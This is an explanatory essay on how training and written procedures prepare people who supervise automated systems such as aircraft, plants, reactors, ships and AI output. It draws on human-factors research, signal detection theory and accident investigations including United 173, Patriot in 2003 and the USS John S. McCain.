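# Training and procedures for people who supervise automated systems

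## What supervisors of automated systems do, and what training and procedures are for

People who supervise automated systems set goals for a machine, watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight. Ship's officers and control-room operators at refineries and power stations also do this work, as, more recently, do people who oversee AI systems. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, call the job supervisory control. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes it as being "on the loop". A driver in stop-and-go traffic is in the loop because she controls the car directly, while a sleeper whose coffee maker runs on a timer is out of it. The supervisor is awkwardly between the two, with nothing to do until she has to act. Employers prepare people for that moment mainly through training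 and written procedures.

### One shift

For example, an operator in a chemical plant that makes its product in batches comes in early to talk to the person she is relieving and look over the trends. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The operator in this example then sets up the batch, enters the target temperatures and arranges her screens so that the values she will need are in view.

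After that she watches, and on most days she has to do little else. The right temperature changes as the batch progresses, so she has to know the course it should follow. On this shift she sees that the cooling valve is further open than she would expect, although the temperature is on target. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and so hides it until the controller can no longer compensate. The operator has to work out whether a sensor is wrong, a pipe has fouled or the reaction is running hot. Then she can leave the controller alone and keep watching, work the valve by hand, stop the batch or call someone more experienced. At the end of the shift she tells her successor what she saw and what she still suspects.

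Monitoring means comparing what the system is doing with what it should be doing, and acting on the difference. In the NASA review *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) emphasize expectation. A skilled pilot reads the airspeed and also asks why it has not dropped as far as it should have by now. The expectation comes from what they call a situation model, the person's current understanding of the system's state and where it is heading. A mental model, by contrast, is general knowledge of how something works. For example, an operator may know from her mental model that a reaction gives off most of its heat in the second hour, while her situation model tells her that today's batch is running hot and will reach its limit in twenty minutes. Researchers usually measure the result as situation awareness, meaning how well a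 person notices, understands and anticipates what is happening.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks of operators as slow and unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are therefore not chosen to suit people's abilities. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

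Operators need practised skills to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while novices made it oscillate around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a novice when he has to take over. Takeovers also demand more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they build it up only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. Someone who has not been controlling the process also lacks a detailed situation model at takeover, and needs time to build one.

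Bainbridge also argues, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, but it is unclear who will notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

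Bainbridge ran no experiment for her five-page paper, which builds its argument on other people's studies. She states some of it very strongly, calling monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible". Mumaw and colleagues are more measured. They report that attention declines considerably over long periods, sometimes in as little as 15 minutes, and conclude that exhorting pilots to stay vigilant will not work. Bainbridge also acknowledges that operators get plenty of practice during normal work when alarms are frequent, so her argument applies most strongly to reliable systems.

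### United 173 and crew resource management

The best-known training for people who supervise automated systems came out of an accident, though investigators did not list automation among its causes. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people on board, was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew lowered the landing gear and felt a thump and a yaw. The green light for the nose gear came on, but the lights for the main gear did not.

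The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The aircraft began circling at 5,000 feet at about 5.12 pm with about 13,300 pounds of fuel. It burned about 220 pounds a minute, so the crew had about an hour. They reasonably spent the first half of that time on the landing gear. They went through the procedure, found that indicators on the wings showed both main legs down and locked, and spoke to the company's maintenance staff, who had nothing to add. The captain then turned to preparing the cabin for a rough landing. At about 5.49 the gauges showed 5,000 pounds. When the captain asked for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer told him that this would "really run us low on fuel", but the captain kept circling. The first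 officer raised the subject of fuel more than once, but only by asking questions. When he announced that the first engine had stopped, the captain asked why. The aircraft came down about six nautical miles from the airport at about 6.15, and ten people died.

The gauges had been accurate throughout, and the NTSB judged the fuel exhaustion predictable. Apparently nobody had the job of watching the fuel. The NTSB named the captain's failure to monitor it as the probable cause. It also found that the other two had contributed by failing either to grasp how critical the fuel state was or to get their concern across. It called the accident an example of a recurring "breakdown in cockpit management and teamwork".

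The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, have its inspectors urge airlines to train crews in "flight deck resource management". Captains would learn participative management, and everyone else in the cockpit would get assertiveness training. The FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations* records the letters between the two agencies. The FAA issued a bulletin to that effect in November 1979. *Non-Technical Skills (“Crew Resource Management”)*, a short history on the practitioners' website Human Factors 101, says the NTSB recommended making the training a requirement, which overstates the recommendation. United had a course running in 1981, and as airlines extended the idea to cabin staff, "cockpit resource management" became crew resource management (CRM).

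Crew resource management (CRM) is training in non-technical skills. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on crew resource management (CRM) and non-technical skills training programmes* (2014) defines these as "the cognitive, social and personal resource skills that complement technical skills". They usually include situation awareness, decision making, leadership, teamwork, communication, and the management of stress and fatigue. In practice the two terms overlap heavily, with Europeans preferring "non-technical skills" and Americans "CRM". The Energy Institute thinks the training suits control rooms, where crews change from shift to shift, because it prepares individuals to work in whatever team is on duty.

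### Procedures and checklists

A procedure states in writing what people are to do, who does it, when and how they do it, and how to confirm that it worked. A checklist is a short procedure for performing or verifying a set of actions, suited to someone who already knows how to do each one. United's DC-8 manual, which the NTSB reprinted in part, had an example of each on consecutive pages. "Preparation for Evacuation" had thirteen steps, from notifying the ground to telling passengers when to brace. One step was to complete the cabin inspection checklist, which listed conditions to confirm: passengers reseated, seat backs upright, loose objects stowed.

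Organisations also sort procedures by the situation that calls for them. The names vary (United's abnormal procedures were "irregular" ones), but the usual division runs like this:

| Type | When a supervisor turns to it | Typical content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Planned work on a healthy system | The usual sequence and the values to expect | Starting a batch |
| Abnormal | A fault that leaves time to read and think | Checks to establish the fault, then acceptable ways to carry on | A landing-gear light that shows "unsafe" |
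| Alarm-response | A particular alarm goes off | Likely causes, a way to confirm that the alarm is genuine, the first action | High temperature in a reactor vessel |
| Emergency | Immediate danger to people or plant | A few actions in fixed order, sometimes starting with memory items, which people learn by heart because there is no time to read | Evacuating an aircraft |

An abnormal situation can become an emergency for a reason unconnected with the original fault, as happened on Flight 173. Once the wing indicators showed the gear down, the manual left the landing to the captain's discretion. The gear instructions that the NTSB reprinted give no time limit or fuel figure.

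### What training can supply and what a document can

A minimum fuel figure is a good example of what belongs in a document. In 1981 the NTSB asked for a rule requiring airlines to print in their manuals the quantity of fuel below which crews should not delay a landing. It had found that crews on the same type of aircraft differed widely in their estimates of how much fuel an approach and a second attempt would use. The FAA replied that existing rules on fuel planning were enough, and in 1982 the NTSB closed the file as "unacceptable action". The printed figure would have been a trigger point, a limit agreed in advance at which a crew member must speak up or intervene. Such a limit is the same for everyone and does not depend on a tired person's memory, and a junior officer can point to it instead of having to win an argument with a captain. Documents are also the better place for the order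 of steps that people rarely perform and for the division of work among colleagues who have just met.

But on the same flight, a written procedure failed because the captain did not follow it. He was supposed to tell the lead flight attendant how much time she had to prepare for the evacuation. By his own account, he set no limit and did not ask how long she needed.

Training has to supply that habit and much else that people can't get from reading, including the timing of a manual correction, the readiness to challenge a superior, and the experience from which a supervisor forms expectations. Bainbridge doubts that classroom theory does much good without practical exercises, because people will neither understand nor remember most of it. Procedures cannot anticipate every fault, so training also has to prepare operators for cases the procedures don't cover. Bainbridge finds it ironic that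 companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence to fill the gaps. Simulators have the same limitation, since nobody can program a fault that nobody has imagined. She therefore recommends that trainers teach general problem-solving strategies and use simulators for events that are rare but known.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that human factors treats variation in how people work as a liability to control, even though few of the field's own remedies, including procedures, would work without people who adapt. That seems right for faults that procedure writers did not foresee, but it is less persuasive for Flight 173, where the variation was leaving out a step that mattered. How much to rely on training rather than documents depends on how fast trouble develops in the job, whether supervisors ever learn that they judged correctly,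 and how serious a mistake would be.

### Design and staffing

Training and procedures cannot make up for a system that does not show its state. If a healthy system and a failed one produce the same display, even a skilled supervisor cannot tell them apart, and a procedure writer has no cue to include. The crew of Flight 173 nearly faced this problem with their landing gear. A corroded rod had let the right leg drop freely, and the fall disabled the switch behind the cockpit light, so the crew could not tell from the panel whether the leg was locked. They could check only because the aircraft had separate indicators on its wings.

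Modern flight decks do not always offer a second source of information. Mumaw and colleagues report that pilots have to piece together what the automatic flight system is doing from scattered indications, and that some important information about its mode does not appear at all. Barshi cites Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which was shot down in 1983, probably in part because the pilots did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode instead of switching to navigation mode. He wants designers to show the system's current state, its next transition and anything blocking that transition. Bainbridge had similarly said that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Barshi recommends good training and support materials "in the absence of better design".

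Staffing also limits what training can achieve. Human Factors 101 advises managers to deal with fatigue at its source and not to expect front-line staff to cope with bad shift arrangements through non-technical skills. Having enough people also matters, but only if they are at their posts. Flight 173 had a third crew member whose duties included the aircraft's systems, but the captain sent him to check on the cabin as the fuel ran down.

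### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of research are relevant here, each with different strengths. Arguments like Bainbridge's explain why a problem should arise but not how large it is. Accident reports give the sequence of events in detail, but investigators start from crashes and seldom count the crews who had the same habits and landed safely. Laboratory experiments can isolate a single effect, such as automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice), but they usually use simplified tasks. Other researchers measure how skills decay or observe how people use procedures at work. Training trials are commonly assessed on four levels, which Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959 and Mumaw and colleagues use in their review: reaction (whether trainees liked the course or thought it useful), learning (how they do on a test within it), behaviour (whether they work differently afterwards)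 and results (whether the organisation sees, for instance, fewer safety violations). A good score on one level does not guarantee a good score on the next, so a popular course may change nothing on the job. Mumaw and colleagues count performance in a simulator as behaviour, which is practical but a little generous, since a pilot in a simulator knows that something is about to go wrong.

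## How time, feedback and the cost of error set the requirements

A job's tempo, feedback and cost of error also determine what its training and documents must each achieve. Tempo is how fast a situation develops compared with how fast a person can detect the problem, diagnose it and act. Feedback must arrive soon enough to be useful. The cost of error includes the harm from needless interventions as well as missed faults, and depends on whether anyone can undo that harm. Only the theory about tempo was developed in control rooms. The others come from research on judgement and perception, so applying them to supervisors requires some inference.

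### The time budget

A supervisor can prevent harm only if the time budget works out:

detection time + diagnosis time + action time < time available

The time available to respond starts running when the fault begins, which may be well before anyone notices it. If an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, as Bainbridge described, most of that time can pass before an alarm sounds. A normal procedure can recover some of it by listing the values to expect at each stage, so that the operator can compare the readings with them.

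Suppose an emergency procedure has 40 steps and each takes 15 seconds to read, carry out and confirm. The whole procedure takes 10 minutes. If the crew has three minutes before the damage is done, it can't finish in time. It would complete 12 steps if it recognised the problem instantly, but only four if detection and diagnosis took two minutes. The procedure's writer therefore has to identify the few actions that stop the damage and put them first, and crews have to learn them by heart.

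Memorising steps shortens only the action time. A person who has memorised four actions gains nothing if she does not recognise the fault they are for, so drills have to include the cues as well as the steps. The best actions to memorise are often those that give the crew more time. If the first four steps in the example cut the heat going into a vessel and extend the time available from three minutes to fifteen, the crew can read the other 36 steps, which take nine minutes, and still finish with three minutes to spare.

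### Skills, rules and knowledge

Drill works because people control their actions in different ways, some much faster than others. Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) describes three levels of control. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly without conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. When no rule fits, the person uses knowledge-based behaviour, which requires stating the goal, thinking of possible plans and testing them by trial and error or against a mental model of the system.

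As a rough guide, a supervisor with only seconds to respond has to rely on skill, while one with minutes can follow a written rule. Working out an unfamiliar fault takes longer still. Rasmussen did not assign times to these levels, and he thought the boundary between skill and rule was blurred because it depends on a person's training and attention. This is useful for trainers because practice can turn a sequence a newcomer follows line by line into one an experienced operator carries out without thinking about each step.

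In *Ecological Interface Design*, a later paper, Vicente and Rasmussen recommended that displays not force people to think at a higher level than the task requires. The same advice makes sense for documents. "Ensure adequate cooling" makes the operator reason about the plant, while "open the bypass valve until flow reads 40" gives her a rule to follow.

Rules can also make it harder to reason about unfamiliar faults. Rasmussen argued that at the rule-based level, people treat a reading as a sign, a cue that triggers an action. To reason about an unfamiliar fault, they have to treat the same reading as a symbol, which represents a property of the system, and they find the switch difficult. He illustrated this with testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. They had interpreted a gauge based on their emergency procedure, and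 kept looking for a procedure that covered their situation, although nobody had written one. Training therefore has to give people practice at recognising when no procedure fits. Documents can help by stating the conditions under which each procedure applies, so that a crew knows when to stop following it.

Rasmussen's scheme is better for sorting tasks than for predicting behaviour. A procedure writer cannot use it to predict which level an operator will use on a given night, or how long the operator will take.

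### Response times in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has put numbers on the time budget. Its American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets out how much time designers must allow before they may count on an operator's action in a safety analysis. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) used such times to decide whether operators could perform an action or designers had to automate it or change the system. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the values from the 1994 edition, where *n* is the number of separate manipulations that an action needs:

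| Type of event | Expected frequency per reactor-year | Diagnosis (minutes) | Action (minutes) | Total for one manipulation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | 1 in 10 or more | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Infrequent | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Limiting fault | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

Diagnosis here is the time from the alarm to the operators' decision about which part of the procedures to use. The values come from simulator measurements made in the 1980s and pooled across plants. They are estimates at the 95% probability level, which allows for slow crews as well as average ones. In a limiting fault, the crew spends 20 of the 26 minutes working out what has happened, so memorising the action would save little time, but better displays and better practice at diagnosis could save a lot. In the 40-step emergency, by contrast, the crew spends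 most of its time carrying out the steps.

GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, reproduces a warning from an earlier edition of the standard that these figures are minimum values for plant design and not a basis for action times in procedures or training. Procedure writers therefore have to time their own plant's crews. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time limits on manual actions.

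Analysts can also disagree about which response time to assume. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean company that designs nuclear plants, discuss a break in the letdown line, a pipe that draws off reactor coolant. Safety analyses for several Korean plants assumed that operators would act after 30 minutes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted 10 minutes for the reference design. The standard gives 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how common analysts consider the event. Lee and colleagues favour the shorter times, which would increase the calculated safety margins, but they accept that someone would first have to verify those times for the Korean plants. They also recommend clarifying the alarm-response procedures, which might speed up the actual response.

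If even a well-trained crew cannot act in time, designers have to automate the action or slow the process down. In *Item B-17*, NRC staff considered whether to require more automation of operators' safety actions. For a 1982 estimate, they assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. They used these assumptions to rank the issue and said that a more rigorous analysis could raise or lower their score by a factor of 10 to 100. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, citing better operator training, plant-specific simulators, risk studies of individual plants and symptom-based procedures, which let operators act on instrument readings without first identifying the fault. It accepted these measures in place of further automation but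 did not show that they had made operators as reliable as the automatic controls.

### Learning from feedback

Supervisors' judgement improves with years on the job only if they find out how their judgements turned out. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines a kind environment as one where feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes directly to the actions or judgements that led to them. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The paper gives the example of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He examined patients' tongues with his fingers and carried the infection from one to the next, which made his predictions come true.

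Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases from which people learn with the cases they later have to judge. They call an environment wicked when the two differ systematically, and more experience may not help people in such an environment. Supervisors face several such mismatches. An operator who stops a batch on suspicion rarely learns whether it would have gone wrong, because stopping it removed the evidence. A reviewer who passes a faulty item hears about it only if someone further down the line complains, so her record looks better to her than it is. Hogarth and colleagues also describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once turned out badly and so never discover that it usually works. An operator who got into trouble for one needless shutdown may then hesitate to order a necessary one.

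Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments that exposed errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for field studies of firefighters and others whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning observable signs that have a stable relationship to what happens next. People must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they detect infections before blood tests come back positive.

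Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein report that it often reflects how consistent the evidence is, even when the evidence is weak. They also find that expertise is usually uneven, so an auditor may be skilled with accounts receivable but much less skilled at recognizing signs of fraud. Similarly, a control-room operator can be an expert when the plant is working normally and close to a novice when it is failing, without feeling less confident.

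In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus that expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify, but these conditions are still qualitative. Kahneman and Klein, who argue from existing research, do not say how quick the feedback must be or how many cases are enough.

Ordinary work often fails the practice condition because faults are rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 contains a fault and a supervisor checks 50 cases a day. She meets a fault about once every 20 working days, and more than a third of 20-day periods contain none. If she needs 30 faults to learn to recognize them, she will wait about 600 working days, or more than two and a half years. The figure of 30 is only an illustration and is probably too low, since if the faults come in ten kinds, she will have seen each kind about three times. She also learns nothing from the faults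 she misses, which are the ones she most needs to see, unless someone tells her about them.

Her employer can supply the missing cases in a simulator, or by inserting known faults into real work and telling her the results afterwards. One inserted fault a day would give her 30 cases in six weeks, including the ones she missed. Hogarth and Soyer found that people who watched a series of simulated outcomes from a random process gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Those problems were much simpler than diagnosing a plant, so the result supports the principle of learning from simulated experience more than it supports any particular course.

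If a trainer puts a fault in every fifth practice case, trainees learn the cues quickly but may also come to expect faults 200 times as often as they occur. Experiments with rare targets suggest that the frequency of faults affects how people search. Trainers therefore have to tell people the real rate, and the document should state how much evidence is enough to act.

Documents can also improve feedback. A log entry that records what the operator suspects and what she expects to happen next is more useful than the bare numbers Bainbridge criticised, as long as the procedure also names someone to find out what happened and tell her.

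Some environments will stay wicked whatever the employer does. Kahneman and Klein expect a statistical algorithm to beat human judgement when the cues are weak, mainly because it applies the same cues in the same way every time. They give the example of lending, where few loans default. Algorithms also do better in highly predictable environments, where people fail through lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein still want people to supervise the algorithms, so delegating the judgement creates another monitoring job. They acknowledge that people grow passive when an algorithm is in charge.

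### How much evidence is enough

Even when a supervisor is good at telling faults from normal variation, someone has to decide how much evidence justifies stepping in. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noise, treats that skill and that decision separately. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021), a paper on mood disorders, explains the standard version. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart faulty and healthy cases lie on average, in standard deviations of the noise. The threshold, β, is the strength of evidence at which the person acts.

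Strength of evidence here means a likelihood ratio. If a certain pressure drop appears in one faulty run in 5 and one healthy run in 50, it is ten times as probable with a fault as without, and its likelihood ratio is 10. Let p be the probability that a case contains a fault, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. To keep the average cost as low as possible, the supervisor should intervene when the likelihood ratio exceeds

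β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A false alarm in this formula is a needless intervention. Given the evidence, the expected cost of leaving the system alone is the cost of a miss times the probability of a fault, and the expected cost of intervening is the cost of a false alarm times the probability that nothing is wrong. These expected costs are equal when the odds of a fault equal the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds are the odds before the evidence, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and solving for the likelihood ratio gives β.

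With one fault in 1,000 cases, p is 0.001 and (1 − p)/p is 999. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention, β is about 10, so the supervisor should wait for strong evidence. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, β is about 0.1. She should then intervene even with no evidence of a fault, because an uninformative reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is above β. She should carry on only if the reading is clearly reassuring. The procedure in this second case should take the form "do not proceed unless", while the procedure in the first can take the form "proceed unless".

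The difference in workload is enormous. For a supervisor with a d′ of 2, the usual bell-curve assumptions give these results:

| Cost of a miss, in needless interventions | β | Faults caught | Healthy cases interrupted | Needless interventions per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% | about 36 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 98% | 56% | about 570 |

At 50 cases a day, the lower threshold produces about 28 needless interventions daily, which few organisations would tolerate for long. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the employer has to raise sensitivity (d′) through better training or displays. At a d′ of 3 and a β of 10, the supervisor catches 77% of faults and interrupts only 1.2% of healthy cases. Training should therefore aim mainly to raise sensitivity, and written procedures should set the threshold.

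### Why procedures should fix the threshold in advance

Swets (1992) pointed out in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that many diagnostic tasks require a threshold to turn graded evidence into a yes or a no. If the procedure does not supply one, the supervisor will improvise one, and people are not very good at this. Locke and Robinson report that healthy people commonly shift their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. They reanalysed an experiment in which participants told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high tone. The best threshold was 0.4 units from neutral, but the control group's average had moved only 0.13 units, about a third of the way. The rewards were small and the task artificial, but if supervisors behave similarly, they will adjust their thresholds too little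 when misses are very serious.

People may not know what trade-off they are making. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) notes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the balance of benefits and harms behind their decisions, or are unaware of it. Experience can make this worse. When faults are rare, a supervisor who ignores weak evidence nearly always faces no consequences, while one who acts on it has to explain a needless stoppage to colleagues. Over time, both learn to wait for more evidence.

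Supervisors can't work out likelihood ratios during a shift, so analysts have to do it beforehand, from records or simulations, and turn the answer into a trigger point such as a pressure, a distance or a quantity of fuel. The result will be rough, because p is often little more than a guess. If faults occur once in 10,000 cases instead of once in 1,000, β rises tenfold. Analysts should therefore try a range of plausible values for p and see whether the trigger point moves much. The formula also leaves out the cost of correct decisions, such as a justified shutdown, but this barely changes β when a miss costs far more. A more important limitation is that the formula treats each case as a single decision on fixed evidence, whereas a supervisor can usually look again.

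### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula has no separate term for irreversible harm, so the costs must account for it. When the supervisor has more than one way to intervene, the formula gives a threshold for each. Suppose a miss costs 10,000 units, a full shutdown 100 and a short pause 1, with p still at 0.001. The threshold is then about 10 for a shutdown and 0.1 for a pause. The procedure should therefore have the supervisor pause on weak evidence, use the pause to collect more, and shut down only if the evidence becomes strong. This works only if the pause holds off the harm and the tempo allows it.

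The best place for a check is therefore just before an irreversible step, because checking again before that point only causes a delay, while even perfect information is too late afterwards. For the same reason, interventions that are themselves irreversible, such as destroying a batch or landing an aircraft on water, require stronger evidence, as long as waiting does not rule out the alternatives.

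The formula stops being helpful at the extreme. As the cost of a miss grows without limit, β falls towards zero and the supervisor should always intervene, which amounts to not running the system. Managers and regulators must decide whether to run it, rather than leaving that decision to the person on shift.

### Five jobs compared

The three factors interact, so a job's requirements depend on their combination. For example, a supervisor with little time has less evidence to judge by, and an agreed trigger point becomes more valuable. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a consultant's blog post written with the help of an AI model, lists takeover time, the frequency of intervention and the quality of feedback among the influences on people who supervise AI. The post is a checklist based on professional experience and contains no measurements.

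In the table below, only the reactor response times are based on measurements. They show how long designers allow operators to respond, and the time available in a given accident may differ. The other cells are judgements based on the theory and the general nature of each job. Conditions also vary within a job. For example, a pilot has far less time to respond during take-off than in cruise.

| Job | Time | Feedback | Cost of error | What follows for training and documents |
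|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Seconds near the ground, often many minutes in cruise | Quick for handling the aircraft, poor for lapses in monitoring that did no harm | A miss can kill everyone on board; abandoning an approach costs fuel and minutes | Drill the first actions and their cues; practise rare faults in a simulator; print limits that any crew member can invoke |
| Ship's bridge officer | Often minutes, but a large ship responds slowly, so the last useful moment comes early | Weak, because a close call may look like a normal passage | Collision or grounding is hard to undo; an early change of course is usually cheap | Practise judging the last useful moment; write down the distances at which to call the captain or change course |
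| Reactor operator | Design allowance of 7, 14 or 26 minutes for one manipulation (measured in simulators) | Serious faults are rare, so most feedback comes from simulators | A major release is irreversible; a shutdown is expensive but recoverable | Practise diagnosis; use symptom-based procedures; automate what crews cannot do in time |
| Pipeline controller | Minutes to hours, with ambiguous readings at first | Slow, because a leak and a faulty sensor can look alike | A spill is largely irreversible; the company can restart a pipeline | Practise with ambiguous data; set a limit on unexplained readings, with authority to shut down without asking |
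| Reviewer of AI output | Set by the reviewer's quota, or by the system if it acts before the review ends | Often missing, because nobody reports back on errors that got through | From a trivial correction to an irreversible action | Insert known faults and report the results; spend most time on costly cases; hold irreversible actions until someone approves them |

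## What accident investigations found and recommended

Most of the requirements above for five jobs are judgements, and accident investigations are one way to check them. If tempo matters as much as the theory suggests, a crew with a minute to act should fail differently from a crew with a night. Five accidents cover that range, from missile batteries in 2003 to a refinery fire in 2022.

### Patriot missile batteries, 2003

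Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its computer classifies the objects its radar tracks and can fire automatically while the crew monitors it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Both times, the computer had classified the friendly aircraft as an incoming missile.

The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado believed a missile was heading for its radar and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that the crew was fully trained, but that the training had focused on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The US Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado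 as the aircraft's flight path changed.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how air-defence crews went from finding and aiming at targets themselves to supervising a process. Patriot operators hand over more of that process when they switch to automatic mode for a ballistic missile, which may arrive too fast for a person to handle. Patriot stopped Iraqi missiles in that mode, but misclassified tracks led to what the primer calls an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces. It adds that, in air defence and many other fields, nobody has a good understanding of what the supervisor's role is or how to train people for it.

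The decision threshold from signal detection theory helps explain the training problem. Failing to fire at a ballistic missile can be catastrophic, while a needless launch wastes an interceptor, so crews should fire on weak evidence. In March 2003, however, nearly all the aircraft over Iraq were friendly, and a needless launch could kill the people on board. It was therefore reasonable to train Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the computer during missile attacks, but they also needed practice at spotting cases in which the computer was likely to be wrong. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance, recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

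The US Navy had faced a similar decision in 1988, when the cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the comparable AEGIS system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending, although AEGIS correctly showed it climbing. The Navy then funded a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed training for air defence teams on AEGIS ships. It is unclear whether similar training would have saved the aircraft that Patriot crews shot down in 2003, because the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data and the Patriot crews had incorrect data. Crews need to be able to question both the computer's data and their own reading of it, and drills in firing quickly do not teach this.

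### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world. At 5.19 am the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time. He ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the lee helm, the station next to the helm, so that the helmsman would only have to steer.

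The crew mistakenly transferred the steering along with the throttles. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, gives the time from the investigators' report as 5.20 and 39 seconds. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to stay on course. When control moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to drift left. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering.

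The captain ordered the ship to slow down. Nobody had linked the two throttles, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one stayed at its old speed for another 68 seconds, which made the ship turn left faster. Sailors at a backup station in the stern then took over the steering. According to the Naval Safety Command's later account, *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, that station was already set to 33 degrees left, and the rudder swung hard that way. The crew regained proper control about three minutes after the helmsman's report, but by then the ship was crossing in front of the *Alnic MC*, a tanker about three times its size. The tanker hit the ship at about 5.24. Ten sailors died in their sleeping quarters and 48 were injured.

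The people on the bridge believed that the steering had failed, but it worked throughout. Nobody pressed the large red button on the console. Professional Mariner reports that the crew thought it transferred steering control to the stern. One of the NTSB's 27 findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted, is that pressing the button would have returned control to the helm and probably avoided the collision.

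Pressing the button is a good example of an action that a crew can take in the seconds before anyone understands a problem. The crew needed only to remember to press it if the wheel did not respond, even if they did not know who had the steering. A memory item for this would easily have fitted the time available, as long as crews had practised it on that console and knew what the button did.

The NTSB found that training on the bridge system had not ensured that the crew could perform basic functions of the watch, such as transferring steering and thrust between stations, and that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to make these transfers. Several sailors on watch were qualified on different equipment. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* quotes an official report which found that they came from a ship with significantly different steering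 controls and that nobody had compensated for the differences. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console, according to the Naval Safety Command.

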